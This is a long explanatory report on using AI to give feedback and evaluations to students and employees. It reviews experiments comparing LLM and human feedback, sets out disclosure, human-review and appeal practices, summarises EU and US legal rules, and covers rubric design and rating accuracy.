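People rated GPT-4's comments highest but gave their lowest ratings to comments they believed an LLM had written. After adjusting for quality, GPT-4's comments scored about one point higher for fairness when people mistook them for human work.

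The trainees guessed for themselves who wrote the comments, so the cause could run in either direction. Someone who finds a comment unfair may decide that a machine wrote it. Jacobsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Mertens and colleagues (2025) that avoids this problem by randomly labelling AI-written messages. Teachers rated the messages labelled "AI" as less credible, useful and fair, and 73% preferred the version with a teacher's label. So the label lowers opinions, although the size of the drop among the trainees is uncertain.

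Any prejudice about the source of the feedback did not seem to change what the trainees did. They carried out 52% of the suggestions in the LLM's comments, 45% of those in the experts' and 42% of those in the fellow students'. Only the quality of the comment, as coded by the researchers, clearly predicted whether they followed a suggestion. Neither their ratings of the feedback nor whether they had guessed its source correctly made a detectable difference. But this analysis had complete data for only 160 people, and the task told them to follow the suggestions, which makes any effect of prejudice harder to detect.

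### A label that half the students didn't believe

The label might matter more when students can choose how hard to work. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) recruited 148 beginners online for a tutorial on making pictures with code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback. One group received it after five seconds, labelled as AI feedback. A second group received it with the same label after a minute, and a third also waited a minute but was told that a human teaching assistant had written it. The study varied the delay because human feedback normally takes longer, and earlier studies had not separated the effect of waiting from the effect of the source.

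Of the 50 people told that their feedback came from a human, 23 didn't believe it. The other 27 worked for about 16 minutes per module, compared with 12 minutes in the AI-labelled group with the same delay. The effect size was 0.61, but the difference missed the strict significance threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance to allow for testing several outcomes. The 23 who didn't believe the label wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who were told the feedback came from AI. They were also more likely to say they had only skimmed the feedback (26%, compared with 7–10% in the other groups).

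Belief in the "human" label was not assigned at random, and the researchers asked about it only at the end, so people who were enjoying the tutorial may simply have been readier to believe that a person was reading their work. We therefore can't conclude that the label motivates people who believe it and puts off people who don't. Morris and Maes say that when everyone who saw the label is counted together, the disbelievers pull the average down towards the AI groups' level or below it. This suggests that a teacher gains little by passing off AI comments as her own, and doing so is also dishonest.

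The believers worked longer but did not rate the feedback as significantly more helpful. People who waited a minute for AI feedback wrote more complex programs than those who got it at once, perhaps because the pause made them think. They did not spend significantly more time on the task.

### Whether students learn as much

None of those experiments tested whether students did better on a later piece of work. Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov (2024) tested this in *Man vs Machine*, a randomised trial with 110 economics students at a London university. They chose two courses in which feedback on one assignment was useful for the next, such as a research proposal followed by the finished project. Each student got feedback from a human instructor, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4. Neither the students nor the people who graded their work knew which.

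Across all the students, neither version of ChatGPT made a statistically significant difference to later grades. Among those who had opened their previous feedback, the ChatGPT 3.5 group scored 0.26 standard deviations lower than the group with human feedback, significant only at the lenient 10% level. The ChatGPT 4 group scored 0.08 lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error around the ChatGPT 4 estimate runs from a loss of about 0.3, which would be worse than the loss reported for ChatGPT 3.5, to a gain of about 0.15. That range is too wide to establish the paper's conclusion that the newer model "helps learning as well as a human".

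Chevalier and colleagues also found signs that AI feedback worked less well for non-white students. Among students who opened their feedback, the effect of ChatGPT was 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations worse for non-white students than for white students. Part of that gap exists because white students apparently did better with AI feedback than with human feedback. Non-white students did an estimated 0.5 or so standard deviations worse with ChatGPT 3.5 than with human feedback, and about 0.3 worse with ChatGPT 4. The chatbots saw only anonymous scripts, so students' names could not have affected the feedback. The researchers compared groups of students in four such ways using a small sample, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

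Two other experiments found a clearer advantage for teachers. In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback*, Er, Akcapinar and colleagues randomly assigned students on a Java programming course to receive feedback from either an instructor or AI, with the same rubric for both. Students who received the instructor's feedback found it more useful, and their lab scores improved more, than those who received AI feedback.

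*Teacher, peer, or AI?*, by Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, reports an experiment with 90 students at the University of Zurich. Each student wrote an assignment about evaluating a school, received feedback from a teacher, a fellow student or GPT-4, and revised the text. All the feedback used the same criteria and template, and nobody knew who had written theirs. The students rated GPT-4's feedback as much fairer than the teachers' (8.49 against 6.69 out of 10). But after revision, those with teacher feedback had better arguments, scoring 3.04 out of 4 against 2.59 with GPT-4, an effect size of 0.82. They also did better on formal matters such as referencing (4.64 against 4.17 out of 6). The source of the feedback made no difference to how well students handled the course content.

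A school that chose its feedback system by student survey would have picked GPT-4 here and got weaker essays. With about 30 students per group, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but prejudice against AI can't explain it because the study was blinded.

Two studies from 2026 found no difference in learning. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 197 American students recruited online. They practised applying a principle of lesson design and took the same test before and after. GPT-5 gave half of them feedback on their particular answers, with a relevant lecture slide and optional audio. The rest got text that experienced educators had written in advance. Scores rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The students knew which kind of feedback they were getting. Those with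 AI feedback found it more specific, clearer and more motivating than the others found the educators' text, and trusted it about as much.

The educators in that study never saw the students' answers, and a student who submitted a second attempt got the same text again. The result suggests that tailored AI comments can match good prewritten ones, which is useful to know for an online course, but the study didn't compare them with comments from a teacher who reads the work. The word "equivalent" in the title is too strong, because the researchers tested only for a difference.

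Grion, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education*, tested whether any difference between AI and instructor feedback was small enough to ignore. They worked with 238 trainee primary teachers in Italy, who planned projects in 47 groups. Each group received comments on its draft from two instructors, from OpenAI's o4-mini or from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. All three sets of groups improved by similar amounts. The o4-mini feedback passed the equivalence test, and DeepSeek R1's passed a weaker test, which checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the instructors' feedback.

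This is better evidence that AI can match a teacher who has read the work, but scores after revision bunched near the top of the scale, where a real difference between the sources of feedback would be hard to see. The students had also helped to write the rubric and were studying assessment, so they probably needed less help than most to turn comments into improvements.

### What could explain the differences

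The quality of the human feedback varied at least as much as the AI's. Teachers in Zurich had about half an hour for each assignment, the British teaching assistants wrote two or three lines, and Zhao and colleagues used prewritten text. AI feedback did worst on learning when compared with the careful Zurich teachers, and best in students' opinions when compared with the hurried British assistants. A claim that AI feedback is "as good as a human's" therefore means little without details of who gave the human feedback and how much time they had.

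The quality of the feedback also seems to matter more for learning than its source, as it did for the debt collectors whose employer swapped the labels. Morris and Maes cite an experiment by Lipnevich and Smith (2008) in which students improved their essays when they got detailed feedback, whether they thought it came from an instructor or a computer. If that holds for LLMs, when students learn less from an AI's feedback, the cause is more likely to be weaker comments than distrust.

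The type of task also matters. GPT-4 kept up with the Zurich teachers on course content, for which it had the lecture slides and readings, and fell behind on argument. Judging an argument means noticing what is missing or doesn't follow, which is harder than checking a text against a list. But task type can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 also fell behind on referencing and formatting, where the rules are explicit and even fellow students' comments worked better than its own.

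Newer models may have closed some of the gap. The reported losses come from ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and the AI feedback in the Java course, while the studies with GPT-5, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 found no significant difference. But the later studies also used prewritten human feedback or had scores near the ceiling, so the model was not the only thing that changed. Only Chevalier and colleagues compared two generations on the same assignments, and their estimates are too imprecise to show that ChatGPT 4 was better. In the meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues, students' opinions of AI feedback improved by about 0.09 standard deviations with each later year of study, but their performance did not improve. None of these experiments used a model newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so current systems may do better than those tested.

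Students also differ in how well they use feedback. Before the Zurich experiment, Weidlich and colleagues asked students about their attitudes to feedback, such as whether they felt they could help make it valuable. Those with average or better attitudes wrote better arguments after teacher feedback than after the other kinds, and the advantage was largest for those well above average. For students well below average, the source of the feedback made no detectable difference to their arguments. Those students also rated the teachers' feedback as less fair than the other kinds, while students with the best attitudes rated all three as about equally fair. A demanding comment may not help a student who takes it as an attack, so teaching students to use criticism could be as worthwhile as improving the comments.

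In the London trial, students had not opened the previous feedback for 17% of the assignments. Including them dilutes any effect of the feedback's source, because those students never read the comments. Excluding these cases gives a better idea of how the comments affect readers, provided that the source doesn't affect who reads. That assumption is safe for the first round, when students couldn't know who had written their feedback, but less safe later. Students who had received ChatGPT's comments were 11 to 12 percentage points less likely to open the next set. This difference was not statistically significant, but a real one of that size would matter over a whole degree.

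To learn from feedback, students also need to act on it after opening it. In a study by Jansen and colleagues (2025), cited by Jacobsen and colleagues, only half of school pupils acted on the AI feedback they received. Most of the learning experiments required students to revise or strongly encouraged it. Where revising is optional, students could learn less from an AI's comments than from a teacher's equally good ones if they find the AI's easier to ignore.

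## Deciding what the AI does, what people are told and how they can appeal

Most experiments on AI feedback compare a person doing the whole job with an AI doing the whole job. Employers and schools can also split the job, for example by having an AI collect the evidence and leaving the scoring, drafting and delivery to a manager or teacher.

### Who should do each job

Whether the AI or a person should do each job depends first on whether there is an objective standard, meaning that competent people who judged the same work separately would nearly always agree. They would agree on whether a call-centre agent confirmed the caller's address, but much less often on whether he sounded sympathetic. The AI can score work against an objective standard once someone has tested its accuracy. Without such a standard, it can find the relevant passages, but a person should score them.

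The AI's role should also depend on the consequences of the result. If the recipient can ignore the feedback without consequences, an AI can do all four jobs. If the result affects pay, a final mark or someone's job, a person should make the decision and the recipient should be able to appeal. This holds even when the standard is objective, because a program that counts missed deadlines perfectly may still attribute them to the wrong employee.

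The final question is whether someone who knows the recipient's circumstances needs to contribute. The saleswoman who missed her goals during a special assignment needed somebody to mention the assignment. That person should contribute before the scoring, because seeing the score first may sway them.

This is how the answers work out in three cases:

| Job | Practice essay | Call-centre scorecard that affects a bonus | Annual review that affects pay |
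|---|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | AI reads the draft | AI transcribes calls and finds passages | AI searches agreed records, and the employee and manager add what is missing |
| Score | AI, with no recorded mark | AI on yes-or-no items, supervisor on the rest | Manager |
| Draft | AI | AI, then supervisor edits | Manager writes, then AI edits |
| Deliver | AI | Supervisor | Manager, in conversation |

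The practice essay doesn't count toward a grade, so the AI can send its comments straight to the student. GPT-4's feedback led to weaker arguments than the Zurich teachers' feedback did, so a teacher with an hour to spare should probably spend it on the students' arguments and leave the rest to the AI. If she later uses the AI's comments to help set a grade, she should read the essay herself.

Suppose an AI checks 400 of an agent's calls each month and marks down 12 of them, each five minutes long. The supervisor needs an hour to listen to those 12, or 15 hours a month for a team of 15 agents. She should also sample a few calls that the AI passed, because it can miss faults as well as flag faults that aren't there. An employer that won't pay for those hours should use the scores only for coaching, in which case the AI can send its notes directly to the agents.

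Managers have no objective standard for much of an annual review, which also involves pay and personal circumstances. They should therefore choose the rating and write down their reasons before asking an AI to tidy the text. David Walton, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, gave Bloomberg Government similar advice. He recommended starting with something a human has written, rather than giving the AI unorganised notes and asking for a full review.

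One objection to leaving the rating to managers is that they can be lenient or biased, and employees in one field experiment thought an AI was fairer than the average manager. An employer could have the manager record a rating first, then show her an AI's score for the same evidence and ask her to explain any large gap to a colleague. That should catch some bad ratings without letting the AI's score influence her first rating. But nobody seems to have tested this on real appraisals, and in the European Union it would probably bring the AI under stricter rules.

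### What makes a human reviewer a real check

A manager who approves 30 AI-written reviews in half an hour has not checked them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a similar example, in which an algorithm sets ride-hailing drivers' pay. A human formally oversees it, but in practice the algorithm decides and appeals rarely change the outcome.

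The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from January 2027, has a demanding definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer needs training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the available primary evidence, which for a call means the recording and not just the AI's summary. She must not default to the system's output, and she needs to know what that output is for, where it is unreliable and which main factors produced it.

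The definition doesn't cover how much time reviewers need or require them to record a reason for each change. An employer can estimate the time by asking a careful reviewer to judge ten cases from scratch, then set workloads to match. Reasons should be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "Raised from 2 to 3 because she confirms the address at 4:10 in the recording" rather than "felt harsh". Reviewers should also note one piece of evidence they looked at for each approval, because otherwise approving would be easier than making a change.

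Even a reviewer with time and authority may use them badly. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each evaluated a made-up employee and could use or ignore an algorithm's score for customer relationships. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one.

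The researchers assigned the high and low recommendations at random, so the quality of the algorithm can't explain the gap. Managers' reluctance to use a low score was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed. Humphreys warns that an employer may then think its system is objective while managers are quietly avoiding the tougher decisions.

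Letting managers change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback raised their use of the low score to 63%. The researchers attribute this to managers feeling that they understood the calculation. Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low one.

Employers should be careful about copying that remedy, because if a manager can change the weights separately for each employee, two people with identical results may get different ratings. It would be fairer for managers to agree on one set of weights for the whole team before anyone sees a score. The experiment doesn't show whether managers would then accept low scores as readily. It also measured whether managers used the algorithm, not whether their ratings became more accurate.

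The opposite failure is signing an AI's draft unread. This is hard to measure because the signature looks the same however long the manager spent on the review. The best hint of how common it is comes from the ResumeBuilder.com survey, where over a fifth of managers who use AI to manage people said they often let it decide alone.

In an online account, *An AI Performance Review with Significant Impact*, an employee describes a review that put them in the bottom 3% of the company and cost them their bonus. The review referred to them as "the author", and they concluded that their manager had given the employee's own summary of the year and some colleagues' comments to Gemini, Google's AI, and had failed to correct its wording. But when the employee gave Gemini the same documents, it produced a far more balanced review, which they took to mean that the manager had edited the text to make it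 harsher. The account is unverified and gives only one side, and an LLM can produce different text from the same input. If the employee is right, though, the manager did intervene, and a rule that "a human must review the draft" would not have protected the employee.

A manager who readily accepts flattering drafts but resists harsh ones can make both mistakes, keeping the AI's overpraise and removing its deserved criticism. Counting how often managers change ratings won't reveal this, so employers should keep the AI's original scores and compare them with the final ones.

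A manager who changes five ratings, and is equally likely to raise or lower each one, will raise all five about 3% of the time. Among 50 such managers, one or two would do so by chance. Raising all five is a reason to read the cases but not to accuse the manager, since the AI may have been too harsh. An employer can find reviewers who don't read the drafts by planting errors in drafts about fictional employees during training and seeing who catches them.

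### Whether to tell people

An employer could reasonably argue against telling recipients about the AI because the label can make them ignore advice that would have helped them. In one case, the label lowered debt collections by about 5%. The employer could add that a manager is responsible for whatever she signs, and that nobody expects her to disclose that she used a spellchecker.

This is a decent argument for not mentioning a spellchecker, but it gets weaker as the AI does more. When a manager signs a review that says "I was impressed by how you handled the March outage", the employee learns something about the manager's opinion. If the AI found the outage in a project log and the manager had never heard of it, she has let the employee believe something false, though she may not have lied in the usual sense. Telling people that a human wrote the feedback when an AI did is a lie.

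Recipients also need to know the source of feedback to judge it and challenge it. They may want to ask whether an old quarrel influenced a manager's criticism, or check whether software transcribed a word wrongly or had no record of their sick leave. An employee who is wrong about the source will look for the wrong kind of mistake. Trusting an AI less is not always prejudice, because its comments are worse on some tasks.

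An employer that hides its use of AI also risks being found out. The employee who spotted "the author" described a visceral feeling of betrayal. They didn't object to AI drafts as such, and later used Gemini for their own quarterly check-in, but they thought a review should be the manager's own work. One account isn't enough to estimate how much trust an employer would lose, and the call-centre researchers did not report what happened when collectors learned the truth. But concealment often fails, as it did with nearly half of the people given the "human" label in the coding tutorial.

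On balance, organisations should tell people whenever an AI scored the work, chose the evidence or wrote a substantial part of the text. Not telling them brings a modest gain, but AI feedback in the call centre still had some benefit when it was labelled honestly. For smaller uses, a useful test is whether knowing about the AI would change how the recipient reads or challenges the feedback. By that test, people should be told if an AI chose which of a manager's notes to leave out, but not if it only corrected her commas.

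The most promising compromise for reducing the label's drawbacks is to state exactly what the AI did. The Hungarian experiment suggests that a manager who wrote the review herself loses little by admitting that AI polished it, whereas a bare "AI-assisted" label could make people think she had passed on AI text unchanged. Stating the AI's exact role also gives managers a reason to do more of the work themselves.

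Another option is to put the notice after the feedback, so that people read the comments before they learn that an AI wrote them. Students in the British study still found Claude's comments useful after learning the source, though an earlier study had a less favourable result. Delaying the notice is honest only if recipients see it before they have to sign, reply or appeal, so it suits practice work better than an annual review.

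A general policy in the staff handbook is better than nothing, but it is the weakest compromise because employees can't learn from it what happened in their own cases.

### Sample notices

A good notice covers what the AI did, what a person did, what hangs on the result and how to question it. For the practice essay, a school could write:

> An AI system wrote these comments from your draft and the course rubric. Your teacher has not read them, and they do not count towards your mark. If a comment looks wrong, you can ignore it or ask about it in Thursday's class.

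For a scorecard that affects a bonus:

> An AI system transcribed 400 of your calls in May and checked each one for four items. Your supervisor, Dana Ruiz, listened to the 12 calls that lowered your score, rated your tone on those calls and decided the result, which counts for 10% of your quarterly bonus. You can hear the calls and read the transcripts here. You can use this form to challenge the result by 20 June.

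For an annual review:

> I chose your rating and wrote my reasons before using AI. An AI system then shortened my text and corrected the language, but did not suggest a rating. I checked the final version against my original. This review affects your pay. If you disagree with it, you can ask Priya Shah in HR for a second review by 31 January.

By contrast, an employee who reads "AI tools may have been used in preparing this document" doesn't know whether an AI fixed a typo or chose her rating.

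The details in the notice have to be true in each case. If the software adds "your supervisor listened to the 12 calls" to every scorecard, the employer will sooner or later lie to someone. The system should add that sentence only after the supervisor has played the recordings and entered her own judgment. The notice should also be hard to miss.

### An appeal, step by step

Suppose the AI wrongly marks an agent down for failing to confirm callers' addresses, the supervisor misses the error, and the agent loses a $150 bonus. A workable appeal could go like this. The deadlines are suggestions, except where the law sets one.

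1. **The agent sees the evidence.** With the result, she gets her score on every item, the rubric, a description of the AI's part, and the recording and transcript of each call that lowered her score. She shouldn't have to appeal in order to find out what she is accused of.

2. **She objects within 14 days.** A short form asks whether a fact is wrong, whether the judgment is wrong or whether something is missing, such as a computer failure that hid the address. She doesn't have to explain how the AI made its mistake. The employer delays any further penalty until it has decided the appeal.

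3. **Someone else reconsiders.** This person did not approve the first result, does not report to the supervisor who did, and can change it. He listens to the calls and scores them before looking at the earlier scores. Running the same AI again would not be an independent check, since it could easily repeat the mistake.

4. **She gets an answer within two weeks.** It gives the decision and the reason, with the evidence for it. In this case he finds that the AI heard "postcode" as "post code red" and so missed the address check in three calls.

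5. **The employer corrects every copy.** It changes the score, pays the bonus and updates her personnel file. It also removes the old result from any notes that an AI will search for her annual review, or the mistake will come back in December as "struggles with verification". Anyone who received the old score gets the new one. The employer can keep the original in a restricted log for audits.

6. **It looks for other victims.** The same transcription error probably affected other agents, including some who didn't appeal. The employer should search their calls and correct their scores too.

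An appeal against an annual review is harder, because the dispute is more often about judgment. The employee should see the manager's reasons, a list of the records the AI searched and any notes the manager gave it. If colleagues commented in confidence, the person reconsidering the review can read their comments and pass on the substance without names. If the substance of a comment would identify the colleague, the comment shouldn't be used to decide anybody's pay.

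A student who disputes a final mark needs a second marker and an answer before the mark affects progression, but a practice essay doesn't need a formal appeal.

A low number of appeals does not prove that the scores are right, because people may think appealing is pointless or fear annoying their boss. Employers should have someone re-score a random sample of unchallenged results and compare the error rate with the rate among appeals.

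### EU law on AI that evaluates people

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties, including human oversight, for the makers and users of AI systems it classes as "high-risk". This class covers many systems that evaluate students or workers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

Systems already in use by that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a scoring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the rules applying. It is unclear how often a vendor could replace the underlying LLM before that counted as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This deadline probably applies to many state schools.

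The European Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation in 2026, explain where it would draw the line:

| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Comments on practice work that do not affect grades | No |
| Grading tests or assignments that count towards a final result | Yes |
| Progress reports that a teacher uses when setting grades | Yes |
| Sales figures that only the worker sees, compared with the company average | No |
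| AI appraisals or rankings that go straight into employee files | Yes |
| Polishing a promotion report that a manager has already completed | Exempt |

Under the draft, a system's classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for it, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself take it out of the high-risk class. The exemption for polishing is narrow. In the Commission's example, the manager has already chosen the rating and written the reasons, and the AI adds no new content. A tool that turns rough notes into an appraisal would not fit that example. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) also notes that a system loses the exemption if it profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their work performance.

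A general chatbot is a harder case, because its maker may not intend it for appraisals. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that gives such a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider. Employers that set up a chatbot for appraisals should get advice on this before December 2027.

The high-risk duties include some of the notices described above. Under Article 26, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. That right applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably won't help many recipients before the same date.

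Some transparency duties that are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). They cover a chatbot that talks to a student directly. They do not appear to require a manager to label a private appraisal that an AI drafted, so employers should not treat them as a substitute for their own notices.

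The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has applied since February 2025. The wording, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, makes an exception for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes call centres that track employees' anger through webcams or voice recognition, and systems that monitor students' attention.

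According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text without biometric data, or a call centre's tracking of its customers' emotions. A system can therefore check a transcript for interruptions or insults, but it may not grade an agent on how angry her voice sounds. A company that analyses customers' emotions needs to be sure it isn't also analysing the agent's, since both voices are on the recording. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission would allow emotion recognition tools for personal training if the data do not go to HR.

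### Data protection and platform work in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to AI feedback about identifiable people. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a dismissal. An organisation can make such decisions only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. On those two grounds, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 would not cover ordinary comments on a practice essay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, so organisations should check the current text.

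A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a manager signs it. The EU's Court of Justice held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an AI rating that managers nearly always follow could count as the decision.

Recipients can also use their general right to a copy of their personal data. In the 2017 Nowak case, the court held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The right to correct inaccurate data did not let him correct his wrong answers, but it could help a student whose script the school has mixed up with someone else's, or the agent whose call the AI transcribed wrongly.

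The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. EU countries had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2831*, 2024). *EU Platform Work Directive*, by the lawyers Parekh and Bell, described uncertainty about how countries would do so. What a worker can claim today depends on the national law.

CMS's *From gig to guarantee* summarises the main rules on automated management. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations. They must tell workers about automated monitoring and decisions, have people oversee both, and review the effects at least every two years. Under Article 11 of the directive, workers can ask for a review of certain decisions, such as an account suspension, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.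 Two weeks is a sensible deadline for other employers to copy.

### US state rules

Colorado's new law comes closest to a full appeal system. From 1 January 2027, it covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about employment or education, including pay decisions. An employer must give notice before using such a tool. If the decision goes against the employee, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and to explain how to ask for more information. The employee can then ask for wrong personal data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision.

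The exceptions are large. The employer has to offer reconsideration only as far as is "commercially reasonable", and it need not correct opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. The agent in the example could have the false record of her address checks corrected, but not the score itself. The act also excludes tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review. An AI that only tidies a manager's text should fall outside the act, but one that recommends a rating used to cut someone's pay probably would not. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. His detailed rules are due by 1 January 2027, and the National Law Review warned that they might arrive close to that date.

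Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for those decisions.

California has two sets of regulations. The first, in force since October 2025, applies the state's employment-discrimination law to automated decision systems and requires employers to keep the related records for four years. The second, under the state's privacy law, covers many larger businesses whose technology fully or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including those on pay and promotion. By January 2027, these businesses must give people notice, explanations and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can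 overturn the decision.

Before employers in New York City use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion, they must have a bias audit from the past year and notify the people affected. This rule would not normally cover an AI that only comments on this year's work, but it could cover one that scores employees to choose whom to promote.

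## Scoring the work accurately

If an employee's work deserves a 4 out of 5 and the AI gives it a 3, her manager can explain the 3 sincerely and tactfully, and she will still come away with a false belief about her work. The tact only makes the mistake easier to accept, and she may spend months fixing a fault she doesn't have.

Scoring work accurately takes five steps. The organisation defines the standard, gathers a fair sample of the work, scores it against evidence, compares the scores with those of trained human raters, and corrects the errors it finds. An LLM will usually produce a score that looks just as definite even if nobody has done any of this.

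### What happens without a clear standard

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, to rate the 2024 performance of each S&P 500 chief executive on a five-point scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". About 60% got the middle rating, "meets expectations", and almost none got the lowest.

That doesn't prove the ratings were wrong, since nobody had said what the expectations were. So the researchers also asked the model to place each executive in a fifth of the group, with a 5 for the best 20% and a 1 for the worst 20%. By definition, about 100 executives belong in each fifth. GPT-5-mini put 0.2% of them, or one person, in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the fifth above it. When it rated five executives at once, the share in the bottom fifth rose only to 0.8%, or four people. The ratings did spread out, but mostly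 upwards, so the average rose.

Companies find the same leniency and centrality in ratings by human managers. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned them from text about business leaders, which is mostly positive. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Nobody knows which chief executives belong in the bottom fifth, so the researchers also created work of known quality. GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three entry-level jobs, each at one of five quality levels picked at random. A separate copy of the model rated the applications without seeing the levels. When it rated them one at a time on the labeled scale, it gave most of the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When it rated five together and was told to place them in fifths, it put about 20% in each.

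Accuracy improved less than that tidy result suggests. This table gives the average gap between the rating and the intended level:

| Scale | One application at a time | Five at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Labels such as "meets expectations" | 0.75 levels | 0.51 levels |
| Fifths | 0.68 levels | 0.53 levels |

Rating five applications at once made the ratings more accurate, but asking the rater to give a fifth of the applications each score made hardly any difference. A rater can give the right number of 1s and still give them to the wrong people. Real applications would probably be harder to tell apart, because here the same model wrote and rated them, and the weak ones were obviously weak (one applicant admitted to having "used Excel a bit").

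### Writing the rubric

The levels in a rubric should be anchored to something a rater can observe, so that nobody has to guess what "meets expectations" means. The earlier support-call criterion could be filled out like this:

| Score | What happened | Evidence to quote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent never identified the problem | The agent's closest attempt |
| 2 | The agent identified it but didn't check with the caller | The sentence naming the problem |
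| 3 | The agent identified it and checked with the caller | That sentence and the caller's reply |
| No score | The caller hung up early, or part of the call is missing | The point where the record stops |

Each criterion should cover one thing. If a criterion is "clear and accurate", raters have to guess how to score an answer that is clear but wrong. Neighbouring levels should differ by something raters can see in the work, because labels like "good" and "very good" leave them to argue about the difference. Before an AI uses the rubric, two people should try it on a dozen pieces of work and rewrite any descriptions they interpret differently. Separate criteria are useful only if their scores don't simply repeat one another.

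Easy agreement can also be a bad sign. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Markers would nearly always agree on the score, but it would reveal little about how well a pupil writes. A call-centre rubric that counts greetings and apologies has the same weakness. Anchors are unsuitable where good work can take many forms, as in design or research, because a narrow description penalises unusual solutions. Raters need a way to flag such work for a person to judge.

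A good rubric helps people agree on what they are scoring, but pasting all of it into a prompt doesn't reliably make an LLM more accurate. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tried 27 prompts with each of three models on psychology assignments that UK universities had already marked. Including the full rubric made no real difference to the accuracy of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and it raised Gemini 3 Flash's average error by 1.3 marks out of 100.

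Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five models that anyone can download on nearly 40,000 essays. Including the full rubric text improved agreement with human scores when a model gave each essay one overall score, but usually reduced it when the model had to give three or six separate scores at once. An organisation should therefore test a short version of its rubric against the full one. It could also try scoring each criterion in a separate request, though this study does not show whether that helps.

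### How much work to look at

A fair sample covers the person's ordinary work. Picking calls at random from the whole year is fairer than using the calls that customers complained about, or whatever the manager remembers from last month. The sample also has to be large enough, because luck has a big effect on a small one.

Rilke and Sliwka examined how well raters allow for luck, using data from an earlier experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka. Online workers had typed out the text in hard-to-read images, on ten pages of ten images each. Human raters saw a worker's result on one randomly chosen page and estimated what percentage of the images the worker had typed correctly across all ten pages. They knew the average worker got 42.5% right. Some also knew their rating would set the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini later got the same information, in a separate prompt for each worker.

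The researchers fitted a straight line to each set of ratings. For a worker who got 30% right on the page, the lines give these ratings:

| Rater | No bonus at stake | Bonus at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 18.3 + 0.573 × 30 = 35.5 | 35.5 + 9.7 = 45.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.2 + 0.525 × 30 = 36.0 | 35.9 |

It can be reasonable to rate someone at 36 when she got 30% right on one page, because one page is weak evidence. She may be a poor typist, or a fairly good one who had an unlucky page or a short time limit. More workers are near the average than far below it, so among people who get 30% on a page, more had bad luck than good luck. Their average score over ten pages will be somewhere between 30 and 42.5.

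How far the estimate should move depends on how much workers really differ and how much luck affects one page:

weight on the page = (spread between workers)² ÷ [(spread between workers)² + (chance error)²]

The standard deviation between workers was 15.5 points. The chance error for a single page is roughly 15 points, about what ten attempts with a 40% success rate would produce. The two are nearly equal, so the page gets a weight of about a half. The worker scored 12.5 points below the average, so the best estimate puts her a little over 6 points below it, at about 36.

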